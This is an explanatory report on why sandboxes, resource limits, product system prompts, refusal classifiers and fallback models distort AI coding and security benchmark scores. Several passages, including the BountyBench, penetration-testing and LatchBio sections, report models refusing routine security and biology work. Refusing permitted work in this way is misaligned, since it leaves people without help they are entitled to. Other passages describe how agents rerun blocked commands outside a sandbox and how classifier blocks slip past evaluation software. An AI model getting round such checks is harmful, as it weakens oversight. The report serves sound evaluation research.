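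That limit doesn't cover the effect of the fallback model used with Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 29.9% of the requests sent to Fable 5 and handled 12.9% of the trials from start to finish. The Fable 5 scores in the main table therefore come from a mixture of two models, and the researchers did not run Fable 5 without the fallback to measure the difference.

### Company policies and product defaults

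A company might reasonably use something like the strict policy, but no major coding product ships with exactly these limits. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, it covers only shell commands, and the built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow the permission rules instead. Sandboxed commands can read most of the machine but can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any others the user adds. The list of websites these commands are allowed to reach starts empty.

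Codex's default sandbox, described earlier, is more restrictive. Cursor also runs terminal commands in a restricted environment by default, as Cursor's *Terminal* explains.

Codex's default sandbox keeps the network off, while Boundary-Bench's strict policy allows 205 domains. The reference solutions to 36 of the 89 tasks download something, and those downloads would all fail in an unattended Codex run with the default sandbox. According to OpenAI, Codex also keeps a project's `.git` folder read-only, so an agent could not commit its work without leaving the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox protects only certain files in that folder.

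Where Codex runs also matters. In the cloud version, a setup phase installs the project's specified packages while the network is on, and the agent then works offline. The agent would probably lose no points on a task that needs only those packages. For all these reasons, the losses of 7 to 18 points are not estimates of how any product's default sandbox would affect a score.

An evaluator can also believe a sandbox is on when it has little or no effect. In Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode, Anthropic says that sandboxed commands can reach sites outside the allowed list unless stricter settings prevent this. In an interactive session in this mode, the agent can also rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox without asking. If the sandbox cannot start because a required program is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. A benchmark that uses small containers could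 easily trigger this last problem, so the sandbox is worth checking before every run, as Davidovich and colleagues did.

When Codex's sandbox does not work inside a container, OpenAI recommends configuring the container to provide the isolation and turning off Codex's sandbox. The score then depends on the container's limits, which may be completely different from those a user of the product would face.

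Boundary-Bench only partly reproduces the restrictions that real companies place on agents. OpenAI says its own policy for Codex allows expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Boundary-Bench's strict policy is similar, but its agents could not request exceptions and were never told that a policy existed. A company could easily put its rules in the project's instructions, and Cursor's experience suggests that doing so would recover some of the lost points. Rerunning Boundary-Bench with a short description of the policy in the prompt would show how many.

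The choice of benchmark probably matters at least as much. Many Terminal-Bench tasks involve installing or compiling software, and scores on these fall most without root access. Scores should fall less on a benchmark of bug fixes in projects with everything already installed. Davidovich and colleagues tested only Terminal-Bench, partly because repeating the audit of every task is expensive. They work for Accomplish AI, which also paid for the study, but they have released the software so that others can check the results.

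Network limits can also make a score more accurate. On SWE-bench Pro, Cursor found that 63% of the successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved an existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the projects' later history, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor made both changes together, so the figures do not show how much of each drop came from restricting internet access. The lower scores are probably better measures of how well these models fix bugs.

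### Memory, processor and time limits

An evaluator's sandbox usually also limits memory, processing power and time. These limits are meant to keep the tests affordable and stable, not to make the agent safer. They can end a run that would otherwise have passed, and readers can't tell from the score when this has happened.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Container software has one setting for the amount of resources it guarantees and another for the ceiling at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The provider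 behind the official leaderboard allowed temporary spikes.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from this strict limit to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 points. The strict security policy lowered the Boundary-Bench bundles' scores on solvable tasks by an average of 7.4 points. The two studies used different benchmark versions and models, so the comparison is rough, but a rarely reported memory setting can matter about as much as a security policy.

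Most of the gain came above three times the recommended amount. Raising the ceiling to that level cut infrastructure errors to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change by more than chance would explain, because most of the runs that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Above that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the extra memory let agents solve tasks in ways that had not been possible before.

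One of these tasks involves fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of Python data packages, which can use up the memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and need far less memory. A tight memory limit favours the second approach even if both would give the right answer, much as blocking a website rules out one method and leaves another available.

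The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Security policies and resource limits may also worsen each other's effects. Compiling CompCert benefited from more memory in Anthropic's tests, and it is also the task on which the strict policy nearly tripled the cost. An agent that has to build its tools from source will often need more memory and time than one that can download them. Boundary-Bench kept each task's standard resources under every policy, so some of the loss it measured could come from agents running into those limits while building workarounds. Neither study varied security policy and resource limits together.

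Most of the extra failures in Boundary-Bench were timeouts, so more time would probably have saved some runs, but nobody has tested how many. The number may be small, since most of the runs that hit the memory ceiling in Anthropic's tests were not on course to succeed. Slow responses from the provider's servers can also use up an agent's time. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because its servers respond more slowly when they are busy, though it has not measured the effect.

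Infrastructure problems sometimes remove tasks from a test. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its older models o3 and o4-mini.

Anthropic recommends that benchmark developers publish the guaranteed resources and the resource ceiling for each task, and that evaluators repeat runs at different times and on different days. Until they do, it advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the test setups are documented and match.

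## Restricted tools and the product's built-in instructions

When a sandbox stops a command, the agent gets an error that usually appears in the log. A product can also limit an agent without producing an error, by withholding a tool or telling the model in advance not to do certain work.

### How a product narrows the agent's options

The model can use only the tools the harness lists for it. An agent without web search has to rely on its files and on what the model learned in training. Its log looks the same as that of an agent that had web search but didn't use it, so finding out whether the tool affects the score requires comparing scores with and without it.

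A product can also include a tool but limit what it can do. A file editor might accept only paths inside the project folder, and a tool for fetching web pages might reject certain addresses. These restrictions apply only to the tool, unlike network limits enforced by the operating system. If the agent also has a command line with internet access, it may be able to use it to download a page that the fetching tool would reject.

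The harness's standing instructions, called the system prompt, might tell the agent to ask about unclear requirements, stop once the tests pass, or decline work unrelated to programming. Nothing technical enforces these instructions, so their effect depends on how the model interprets them and can vary between models and between runs.

An instruction to ask questions is useful when a developer is at the keyboard, but it can end an unattended run before the work is done, which is especially harmful on long tasks. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten human professionals look for security weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. They asked the professionals to work for at least 10 hours. GPT-5 in Codex finished in under 20 minutes, while GPT-5 in the researchers' own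 scaffold, ARTEMIS, ran for 16 hours. ARTEMIS also summarises its progress and starts fresh sessions, so Codex's instructions are only one possible reason for the difference.

### Scores with and without tools

Anthropic's June 2026 system card covers Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with those safeguards lifted. The table shows Mythos 5's scores on eight benchmarks and how much tools improved the scores of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

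| Benchmark | Task | Mythos 5, no tools | Mythos 5, with tools | Gain | Mythos Preview's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchCAD (1,000 files) | Write code that recreates a 3D object from pictures | 37.9% | 65.0% | +27.1 points | +25.4 points |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 72.7% | 87.6% | +14.9 | +15.1 |
| ChartMuseum | Answer questions about charts | 85.9% | 93.2% | +7.3 | +11.5 |
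| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level academic questions | 59.0% | 64.5% | +5.5 | +7.9 |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Answer questions about charts in scientific papers | 88.9% | 93.5% | +4.6 | +6.3 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Find small buttons and menus in screenshots | 87.3% | 90.7% | +3.4 | +13.7 |
| LAB-Bench FigQA | Interpret figures from biology papers | 88.9% | 90.7% | +1.8 | +6.9 |
| ChartQAPro | Answer questions about varied charts and dashboards | 71.6% | 72.9% | +1.3 | +2.4 |

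The tools provided in the "with tools" setting differ by row. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model could search the web, fetch pages and run code. On the other seven benchmarks, it had a container with Python and a tool for cropping images. BenchCAD shows the largest gain, probably because Python lets the model render its object and compare it with the pictures before submitting.

Tools also change which model scores higher. Mythos 5 beats Mythos Preview on all eight benchmarks without tools, but Mythos Preview leads on three when both have tools, two of them by less than a point. The clearest reversal is on ScreenSpot-Pro, where Mythos 5 leads by 8 points without tools and trails by 2.3 with them. Anthropic had shrunk the screenshots to at most 1,568 pixels on a side for Mythos Preview and 2,576 for Mythos 5. The cropping tool may have let Mythos Preview recover detail lost in the shrinking,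 in which case much of the 8-point lead came from image size.

A product's limits can affect a score even when the model uses no tools. Anthropic says customers cannot reproduce its no-tools results on Humanity's Last Exam through the public API because some questions take longer than the API's one-hour limit.

### What changed between the three GDP.pdf scores

GDP.pdf has 100 questions about documents from fields such as finance, law and healthcare. Its developer, Surge AI, grades each answer against a list of conditions written by experts. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi reports a score of 29.8% for Fable 5 and says an internal harness and Python tools raise it to 72.7% and 87.6%. The system card does not support treating these three figures as one series.

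| Score | Model | Harness | Tools | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29.8% | Fable 5 | Surge AI's | None | Questions where the answer met every condition |
| 72.7% | Mythos 5 | Anthropic's | None | Average share of conditions met |
| 87.6% | Mythos 5 | Anthropic's | Python and image cropping | Average share of conditions met |

The 29.8% and 72.7% scores were measured with different model safeguards, harnesses and scoring methods. Surge's harness dropped oversized files, while Anthropic's cut them down to fit.

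The scoring method alone could account for a gap of this size. If each question had four conditions and the model met each one independently 72.7% of the time, it would meet all four on 0.727^4, or about 28%, of the questions. The real number of conditions varies and some are harder than others, but scores of 29.8% and 72.7% could easily reflect similar performance.

Anthropic's harness does not seem to have raised scores either. The company says it could not reproduce Surge's numbers and that its own results were lower under both scoring methods.

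Only the step from 72.7% to 87.6% measures the effect of tools, because the model, harness and scoring method stayed the same. But this step also changed how the model received the document. The harness put the PDF directly into the prompt when the model had no tools and placed the file in the container when it did.

The measured effect of the tools also depends on the scoring method. In the four-condition example, raising the average share of conditions met from 72.7% to 87.6%, a gain of about 15 percentage points, would raise the share of fully correct answers from 28% to 59%, a gain of about 31 points.

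The format of the files can also affect scores. On OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark about US Treasury documents, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2% in Anthropic's test, where it read extracted text, and 48.1% in a test by the data company Databricks, where it read the pages as images. The harnesses may have differed in other ways, but a product that gives its agent only page images could lose many points on this kind of work.

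### Refusals in product harnesses and custom scaffolds

Two 2025 security studies ran the same or closely related models in both product harnesses and researchers' scaffolds, and reported refusals. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used 25 real software systems with 40 known vulnerabilities. Agents had to find a vulnerability (Detect), demonstrate one they had been told about (Exploit), or fix it (Patch). Every agent could run any terminal command and had up to three attempts at each task.

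| Model and harness | Safety refusals | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high in Codex | 14.1% | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| o3-high in the researchers' scaffold | 0.37% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| o4-mini in Codex | 11.2% | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code | None | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking in the researchers' scaffold | None | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

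The same OpenAI model refused about 38 times as often in Codex as in the custom scaffold. The researchers suggest that Codex's system prompt was responsible, because it limited the agent to certain functions and told it to be "safe". That is plausible, but the difference could also have come from their own prompt, which made clear that the work had a legitimate purpose and may have discouraged refusals. Claude Code, also a commercial product with its own instructions, produced no refusals.

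o3-high refused more often in Codex but still scored higher there on all three kinds of task. Codex had special tools for reading and editing code, while the custom scaffold ran plain terminal commands and had limits of 50 model calls and 8,192 tokens of input and output. These differences probably hid any drop in score from the refusals. The repeated attempts would also have helped, because an agent that refused once could still pass on another try.

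Refusals may have affected Detect tasks more than the average refusal rate suggests. In run times published by Zhang and colleagues, at least ten of o4-mini's 40 final Detect attempts in Codex lasted under 20 seconds, while every final Patch attempt took more than three minutes. Immediate refusals would explain this pattern, though crashes could also produce very short runs. If refusals were the cause, they would have lowered the Detect score with little effect on the Patch score.

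The university network study is smaller but includes a closer match. The table below compares two models across several harnesses. CyAgent, MAPTA and ARTEMIS are research scaffolds.

| Model | Harness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Code | Refused, no findings |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | CyAgent | 7 findings, 4 valid |
| GPT-5 | MAPTA | Refused, no findings |
| GPT-5 | Codex | 7 findings, 4 valid |
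| GPT-5 | CyAgent | 5 findings, 4 valid |
| GPT-5 | ARTEMIS | 11 findings, 6 valid |

Lin and colleagues attribute the refusals to scaffolding and prompting, because ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without any refusals. For Claude, however, they compare Claude Code with a version of ARTEMIS that combined Sonnet 4 with several other models. Comparing Claude Code with CyAgent is cleaner, since both used only Sonnet 4 with the same task instructions, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of the system prompt because their tools and workflows also differed.

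The GPT-5 results show that refusals also occur outside commercial products. GPT-5 attempted the work in Codex but refused it in MAPTA, a scaffold designed for security testing. MAPTA accepts only a list of targets, so GPT-5 got different instructions there than in Codex. One result for each combination of model and agent is also not enough to estimate a refusal rate.

Another research scaffold, Incalmo, also had no findings, but it got stuck early in the task and did not refuse.

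### Separating the product's instructions from the model's training

Using the same model in another program should remove refusals that come from a product's instructions, but not those trained into the weights. *Cybench* (2024), a set of security challenges, recorded refusals in its researchers' own scaffold, without any vendor's product prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, refused a decryption challenge in two versions of that scaffold.

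The meaning of a low score depends on whether the refusals come from the product's instructions or the model's training. If Claude Code's instructions cause a refusal, its users can't get help with that task, but someone with API access can leave out the instructions, just as they can leave out the approval prompts. Testing Claude Code with its normal prompt would therefore underestimate the risk from API users. A trained refusal affects both groups, at least until someone finds a way around it.

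The two causes can also interact. Training determines how strictly a model interprets an instruction to be safe, so the same system prompt could make one model refuse and have no effect on another.

To separate them, an evaluator would do two sets of runs with the same weights, tools, settings and task wording. One set would use the product's system prompt, and the other would use a copy without the instructions suspected of causing refusals. Deleting the entire prompt is easier, but it may also remove useful guidance on the tools and lower the score for an unrelated reason. The evaluator would count refusal-classifier blocks separately. If refusals fell in the second set, the deleted instructions contributed to them. Any remaining refusals would come from training, the task wording or the rest of the prompt.

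A difference as large as the one in BountyBench would show up clearly with 100 runs per prompt. Distinguishing a 4% refusal rate from a 2% rate would take around 1,100 runs per prompt, assuming independent runs and an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Claude Code has a command-line option that replaces the system prompt, which makes it fairly easy to test the prompt's effect separately. A user quoted by thezvi used it to run Fable 5 with a single full stop as the system prompt. Neither BountyBench nor the ARTEMIS study changed the prompt while keeping everything else the same.

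The closest evidence comes from conversations, not agent tasks. Anthropic tested Fable 5 through its API without a system prompt and on its consumer site, claude.ai, which adds one. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time through the API and 96% of the time on claude.ai. Its refusal rate for harmless questions on the same subjects was zero through the API and 0.45% on claude.ai. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused fewer of these harmless questions on claude.ai (0.03%) than through the API (0.21%).

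Built-in instructions can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal without making it refuse much more harmless work. That may not hold for security tasks, where harmless and harmful requests often look alike. Anthropic also found that the new prompt had less effect on one unwanted behaviour in these conversations, and says it may need to address that behaviour in training.

### When a blocked website makes the score more accurate

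Some restrictions stop an agent from looking up a test's answers. The 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam are discussed widely online, so an agent with web search could find an answer without working it out. Anthropic blocks known sources of answers in both the search tool and the page-fetching tool.

The blocklist contains just over 40 text strings. The software converts both the web address and the list entries to lower case and removes their slashes, then blocks the address if it contains any entry. Some entries cover entire sites, such as Hugging Face and the homework site Course Hero, while others cover a single paper, code repository or social media post.

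This method is simple but imprecise. The entry "last-exam" blocks pages about Humanity's Last Exam, but it would also block a student's blog post with "my-last-exam" in its address. Blocking all of Hugging Face removes many datasets unrelated to the test. That probably matters little for a set of academic questions, but a block on the same site made one Boundary-Bench task impossible.

A blocklist also misses pages that nobody has added to it. Anthropic therefore has Claude Opus 4.6 review every transcript for signs that the tested model got an answer from a source about the test, and marks confirmed cases as wrong. This could slightly underestimate the tested model's ability, because it might have solved some of those questions without help.

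Anthropic does not give Mythos 5's score without the blocklist, so the size of the blocklist's effect is unknown. Blocklists also make scores from different companies harder to compare. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained 10.8 points from tools on this test, about twice as much as Mythos 5, but Anthropic took that figure from published results. GPT-5.5 may be better at using search, or it may have been tested with different tools or a less thorough blocklist.

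Other benchmarks build the restriction into the task. ProgramBench gives an agent a compiled program and its documentation, and the agent must write code that behaves the same way. The agent has no internet access and no tools for converting the program back into source code. The original projects are open source, so an agent with internet access could download the code it is supposed to write.

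## Refusal classifiers and fallback models

Replacing the product harness does not remove the provider's refusal classifiers. If they block a request, the run can end, or a weaker model can answer instead and the score may still appear under the stronger model's name. Anthropic has documented this process in detail for Claude Fable 5.

### What Fable 5's classifiers cover

When Fable 5 came out, The Decoder reported that Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to copy its abilities). In the system card, Anthropic lists a fourth area, work that could speed up the development of frontier AI models. The new classifiers add to older ones that block harmful chemical and biological uses.

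Anthropic says it prioritized robustness and coverage over precision in its classifiers to launch sooner, which meant that some harmless requests would trigger them. It charges for requests blocked before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, those were biology, frontier AI development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage are free, which suggests that the cyber classifier produces more false positives and that wrongful blocks affect security benchmarks more.

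Fallback rates in ordinary use are a poor guide to how often a benchmark will trigger the classifiers. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. In Boundary-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 handled 12.9% of the Fable 5 trials from start to finish, and most of those tasks were unrelated to hacking.

Coverage also differs between models from the same company. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, biology and chemistry questions trigger a fallback on Fable 5 but not on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less dangerous in those areas. Opus 5 could therefore beat Fable 5 on a biology benchmark even if Fable 5 were better at biology.

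### From a flagged request to a response

Suppose an agent running on Fable 5 has spent nine steps examining a test server, and at the tenth step it has to write code that exploits a weakness. The harness sends the usual record of the run, and the cyber classifier flags it. What happens next depends on how the request reached Anthropic. The system card describes these arrangements at launch:

| Route | What happens to a flagged request | How Anthropic signals it |
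|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | The latest Opus model answers (Opus 4.8 at launch) | The app tells the user which model answered |
| Messages API, which other programs use | Anthropic blocks it, unless the developer has set up a fallback | The response gives a reason and a category |
| Some other Claude interfaces | The latest Opus model always answers, and users cannot change this | The session log records an event |

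Anthropic's help pages now describe a somewhat different routine in the apps. Anthropic says users are opted into automatic switching on Opus 5. After a block on Fable 5, it says, a user can edit the message and try again, or manually send it to a less capable model.

Evaluators mostly use the API, where a block is easy to miss. The server returns HTTP 200, the code for a successful request, with no content and a stop reason of `refusal`. A separate field usually gives the category, such as `cyber`. Software that checks only for errors will miss the block. In a batch of requests, the API labels a refused item "succeeded".

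The classifier can also interrupt an answer partway through. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text, but a harness that ignores the stop reason could treat it as a complete answer.

An evaluator's scaffold can trigger some of these blocks. Many research scaffolds prompt the model to write out its reasoning before each action, for example in a "thought" field. Anthropic warns that asking for reasoning in a scratchpad, in JSON output or in a tool's input can trigger the classifier against reasoning extraction. Because this request can be in the system prompt or a tool description, it may be present in every task in the benchmark. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, and its default fallback setting leaves the refusal in place. The same model could therefore have very different refusal rates in two scaffolds on the same harmless tasks.

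### What changes when another model takes over

Developers can let Anthropic choose the fallback model for each category or specify up to three models themselves. The response includes the name of the model that answered and normally a marker where one model took over from another.

One block can affect the rest of a run. Once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic usually sends its later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour, which it calls sticky routing. If the classifier blocks step 10 of a 60-step run, Opus 4.8 may answer that request and the 50 after it. Only the first of these 51 requests carries a handoff marker, because the classifier did not decline the later ones, so a script that counts markers would record one fallback instead of 51.

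Sticky routing could also make repeated runs less independent. Anthropic identifies a conversation by a hash, a code computed from its earlier text, and keeps the record for the whole organisation. If a task's opening prompt triggers the classifier, another run that starts with the same prompt within the hour might go straight to Opus 4.8.

The fallback model, Opus 4.8, cannot read the private reasoning that Fable 5 produced earlier in the run, so it has to continue from the visible messages and tool results. If the block came in the middle of an answer, Opus 4.8 sees Fable 5's partial text and continues from it only if the harness streams responses, meaning that it receives the text piece by piece. A pass on a run that switches models doesn't show what either model would have achieved alone.

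Fallbacks can also fail. If Opus 4.8 has reached its rate limit, the API returns the original refusal, so running many tasks in parallel could cause some runs to fail. The fallback setting also does not apply to model calls made inside a tool, so an agent with a working fallback might delegate part of its task to a subagent that has none.

### What an evaluator sees in Inspect

The Inspect framework converts Anthropic's `refusal` stop reason into its own, `content_filter`. According to UK AISI, Inspect's basic agent, `react()`, stops at the first refusal by default, while `deepagent()` retries up to three times. The retries probably help very little, since Anthropic warns that sending the same request to the same model usually leads to another refusal.

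Inspect then scores whatever the agent left behind. The score is usually the misleading zero described earlier, though an agent that had already finished the important work could still pass. Evaluators can change this behaviour in two main ways.

The `fail_on_refusal` option ends the run with an error that names the model and the refusal category. By default, Inspect stops an entire evaluation at the first error, so one blocked task could end a test of several hundred tasks unless the evaluator also sets Inspect to continue after errors. The option can also apply to the grading model, which may refuse to read dangerous material, but evaluators can exempt the grader. A scaffold that runs in the same process as Inspect may catch the error and continue, but an agent connected from inside a sandbox cannot suppress it this way.

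The `fallback_models` option lets another model answer instead. For Fable 5, the only permitted choice is currently Opus 4.8. Inspect records the requested model, the model that answered and the number of fallbacks, which it totals for each task. It also counts the requests that sticky routing sent straight to Opus 4.8, so its totals are more reliable than a count of handoff markers.

This option works only through Anthropic's API. Inspect ignores it and prints a warning when the model runs on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service, or when requests are sent in batches. An evaluator who moves a test from Anthropic's API to one of these services could therefore switch from testing a mixture of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 to testing Fable 5 alone, with blocked tasks, without changing the fallback setting.

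Evaluators may not be able to tell from the logs why a fallback happened. UK AISI says the API leaves out the refusal category when a fallback succeeds, but Anthropic's current documentation lists the category as part of the handoff marker. Evaluators who need to separate cyber blocks from biology blocks should check the raw responses. Inspect's cost estimates also leave out some declined attempts that Anthropic charges for, so a test can slightly exceed its spending limit.

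### OpenAI's blocks and trusted access

Inspect's fallback option does not cover OpenAI's models, so it would not have rescued the Boundary-Bench runs that OpenAI's servers cut short.

Anthropic offers more permissive access under a separate model name, Mythos 5, whereas members of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme get it on the same model everyone else uses. Two research teams could therefore run the same OpenAI model in the same harness and get different scores on security tasks because only one team had enrolled. Evaluators should state what kind of access they had when they publish a score.

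### Four events that can look alike

A missing or poor answer can have several causes, and the final score does not distinguish between them.

| Event | What the evaluator's software receives | How to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Usually ordinary text in which the model declines | Have a person or a judge model read the output |
| A classifier blocks the request | Little or no content, a refusal stop reason and usually a category | Count the stop reasons and categories |
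| The response is empty | No content and no recorded reason | Check the raw response, then repeat the request |
| The provider reduces the model's capability without notice | An apparently normal answer | Compare it with the same model without the safeguard |

The first two rows can't always be told apart. Anthropic says in a billing guide for Fable 5 that a refusal by the model itself can also carry the `refusal` stop reason, and tells developers to use the category to see which classifier acted. But the category can also be missing when a classifier blocks a request that fits none of the named areas. Counting `refusal` stop reasons therefore gives a good estimate of how many requests were refused, but a somewhat weaker estimate of how many the classifiers blocked.

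An empty response may mean that the classifier blocked the request and the evaluator's software failed to save the stop reason. It may also mean that the connection dropped or that the model used its whole output allowance on hidden reasoning. Repeating the request helps separate temporary faults from consistent blocks.

### Fable 5's unannounced limits on AI development

Anthropic did what the last row of the table describes when it released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The model's safeguard on frontier AI development worked differently from the others. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from the newsletter Interconnects, quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic said the safeguard would not be visible to users and would not switch to another model. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively.

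Anthropic named three possible methods: modifying the prompt before the model received it; using steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity while it runs; and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of parameters. The targets included work on pretraining pipelines, systems that spread training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic said its reason was to avoid speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards.

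Anthropic dropped the invisible safeguard within days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes time. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. The June 11 changelog in Anthropic's system card confirms the change, and the API now has a `frontier_llm` refusal category.

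While the original safeguard was active, an evaluator could have received a deliberately weakened answer with a normal stop reason, no fallback marker and the correct model name. No setting in Inspect would have detected this. The safeguard probably affected few tests. In another post, Willison quotes Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But evaluators running a benchmark on building training systems could have been among the most affected users.

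Rerunning such a benchmark today would give only partial evidence of whether the old, invisible safeguard weakened the original answers. If the visible classifier flags a task, the old safeguard may have affected it too, but Anthropic says invisible safeguards can be narrower, so the two may not have covered the same requests. A better check would compare Fable 5's original answers with answers from the same weights without the safeguard, but most outside evaluators don't have access to the model in that form.

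### How much refusal comes from the filter

BioSecBench-Refusal gives the clearest breakdown of refusals by filters and by models. It contains 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology research and 46 "Red-Team" tasks, fictional scenarios that hide a biosecurity hazard. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, from the biology software company LatchBio, reports that refusal rates across 16 combinations of model and harness ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Filters accounted for more refusals than the models did in most combinations.

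The benchmark presents tasks in two ways. It either asks the agent to do the work or asks it to judge whether the work should be accepted on safety grounds. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on routine tasks show why this matters:

| What the agent had to do | Blocked by the API filter | Refused by the model | Filter's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the task | 40% | 4% | About 91% |
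| Judge whether to accept the task | 40% | 20% | About 67% |

The claim that two-thirds of refusals come from the filter is based on the second row, so it describes only one model in the Pi harness on an unusual kind of question. The first row is more relevant to capability scores. GPT-5.5 could have completed at most about 56% of these legitimate tasks, however well it knew the biology, and attributing the refusals to the model's own caution would have been wrong about nine times in ten.

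The filters also seem to react mainly to wording. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, which had been written to avoid obvious warning words. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. LatchBio concludes that wording triggers the refusals in both sets. The routine tasks often contained words such as "pathogen", while the hazardous ones contained technical terms such as "DNA assembly" that a filter might also recognise. If LatchBio is right, two equally difficult biology benchmarks could produce quite different scores because one uses more alarming vocabulary.

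Filtering also makes the model's own judgement harder to study. The filter stopped 40% of routine tasks before GPT-5.5 could assess them, so LatchBio treats its estimates of how well the models recognise hidden hazards as preliminary.

### Empty responses in a test of dangerous capabilities

A benchmark that does not separate these events can be very misleading. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks. One part of the test used 298 scenarios in which an automated attacker pressed the model for dangerous information over five turns. The share of turns that returned no content ranged from zero for three older models to 78.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. It was 28.0% for GPT-5.5 and 2.3% for Kimi K3.

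Jin and colleagues suspect that the providers' servers filtered the responses, because the empty Claude responses had no error field. They call these refusals silent, but the API may have marked them. Anthropic says that, from Claude 4 onwards, its API gives streamed responses the `refusal` stop reason when a classifier intervenes. This stop reason is not an error, so software that checked only for text and errors would have missed it. This explanation fits the results across models, since the older Claude 3 Haiku returned almost no empty turns, while the three Claude 4 models returned them at least two-thirds of the time. One flagged message can also lead the classifier to block every later turn in the conversation, so some of the empty turns may share a cause.

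The scoring counts an empty turn as a successful refusal. The next table shows how much that choice affects the Claude models' defence scores (out of 100).

| Model | Empty turns | Published score | Only dialogues with no empty turns | Fully empty dialogues count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.8% | 89.9 | 69.4 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 99.6 | 98.8 | 28.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 99.6 | 98.5 | 23.7 |

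The published scores describe the service reasonably well, since an attacker learns nothing from an empty reply. They are much weaker evidence about the models. Opus 4 looks about 20 points weaker when the filter is not involved. Opus 4.5 and 4.8 still do very well, but only 37 and 57 of the 298 dialogues, respectively, had no empty turns, and those were presumably the ones that looked least dangerous. The last column is a deliberate worst case, not an estimate of how the models would behave without the filter.

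The same choice can reverse a ranking. On a separate set of 200 technical questions, Opus 4.8 refused 1% in visible text and returned nothing for another 17%. Jin and colleagues score a model by multiplying how often it answers by how usable its dangerous content is. If empty responses count as safe, Opus 4.8 scores 63.9 and looks safer than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scores 69.6. If only written refusals count, Opus 4.8 rises to 77.2 and looks more dangerous. Counting empty responses as safe is more useful to a company buying access through the same API, while counting only written refusals is more useful to someone worried about what the model could do if the filter failed.

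Empty responses that make a model look safer in one part of FUSE can lower its capability score in another. The benchmark also includes 3,773 multiple-choice science questions and counts an empty reply as a wrong answer. Opus 4.8 got 78.4% of the biology questions right, compared with 84.7% for the older Opus 4.5, even though it did better than Opus 4.5 in chemistry. A filter that blocked some biology questions would produce that pattern, but Opus 4.8 may simply have been weaker in biology.

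### When the failures are not refusals

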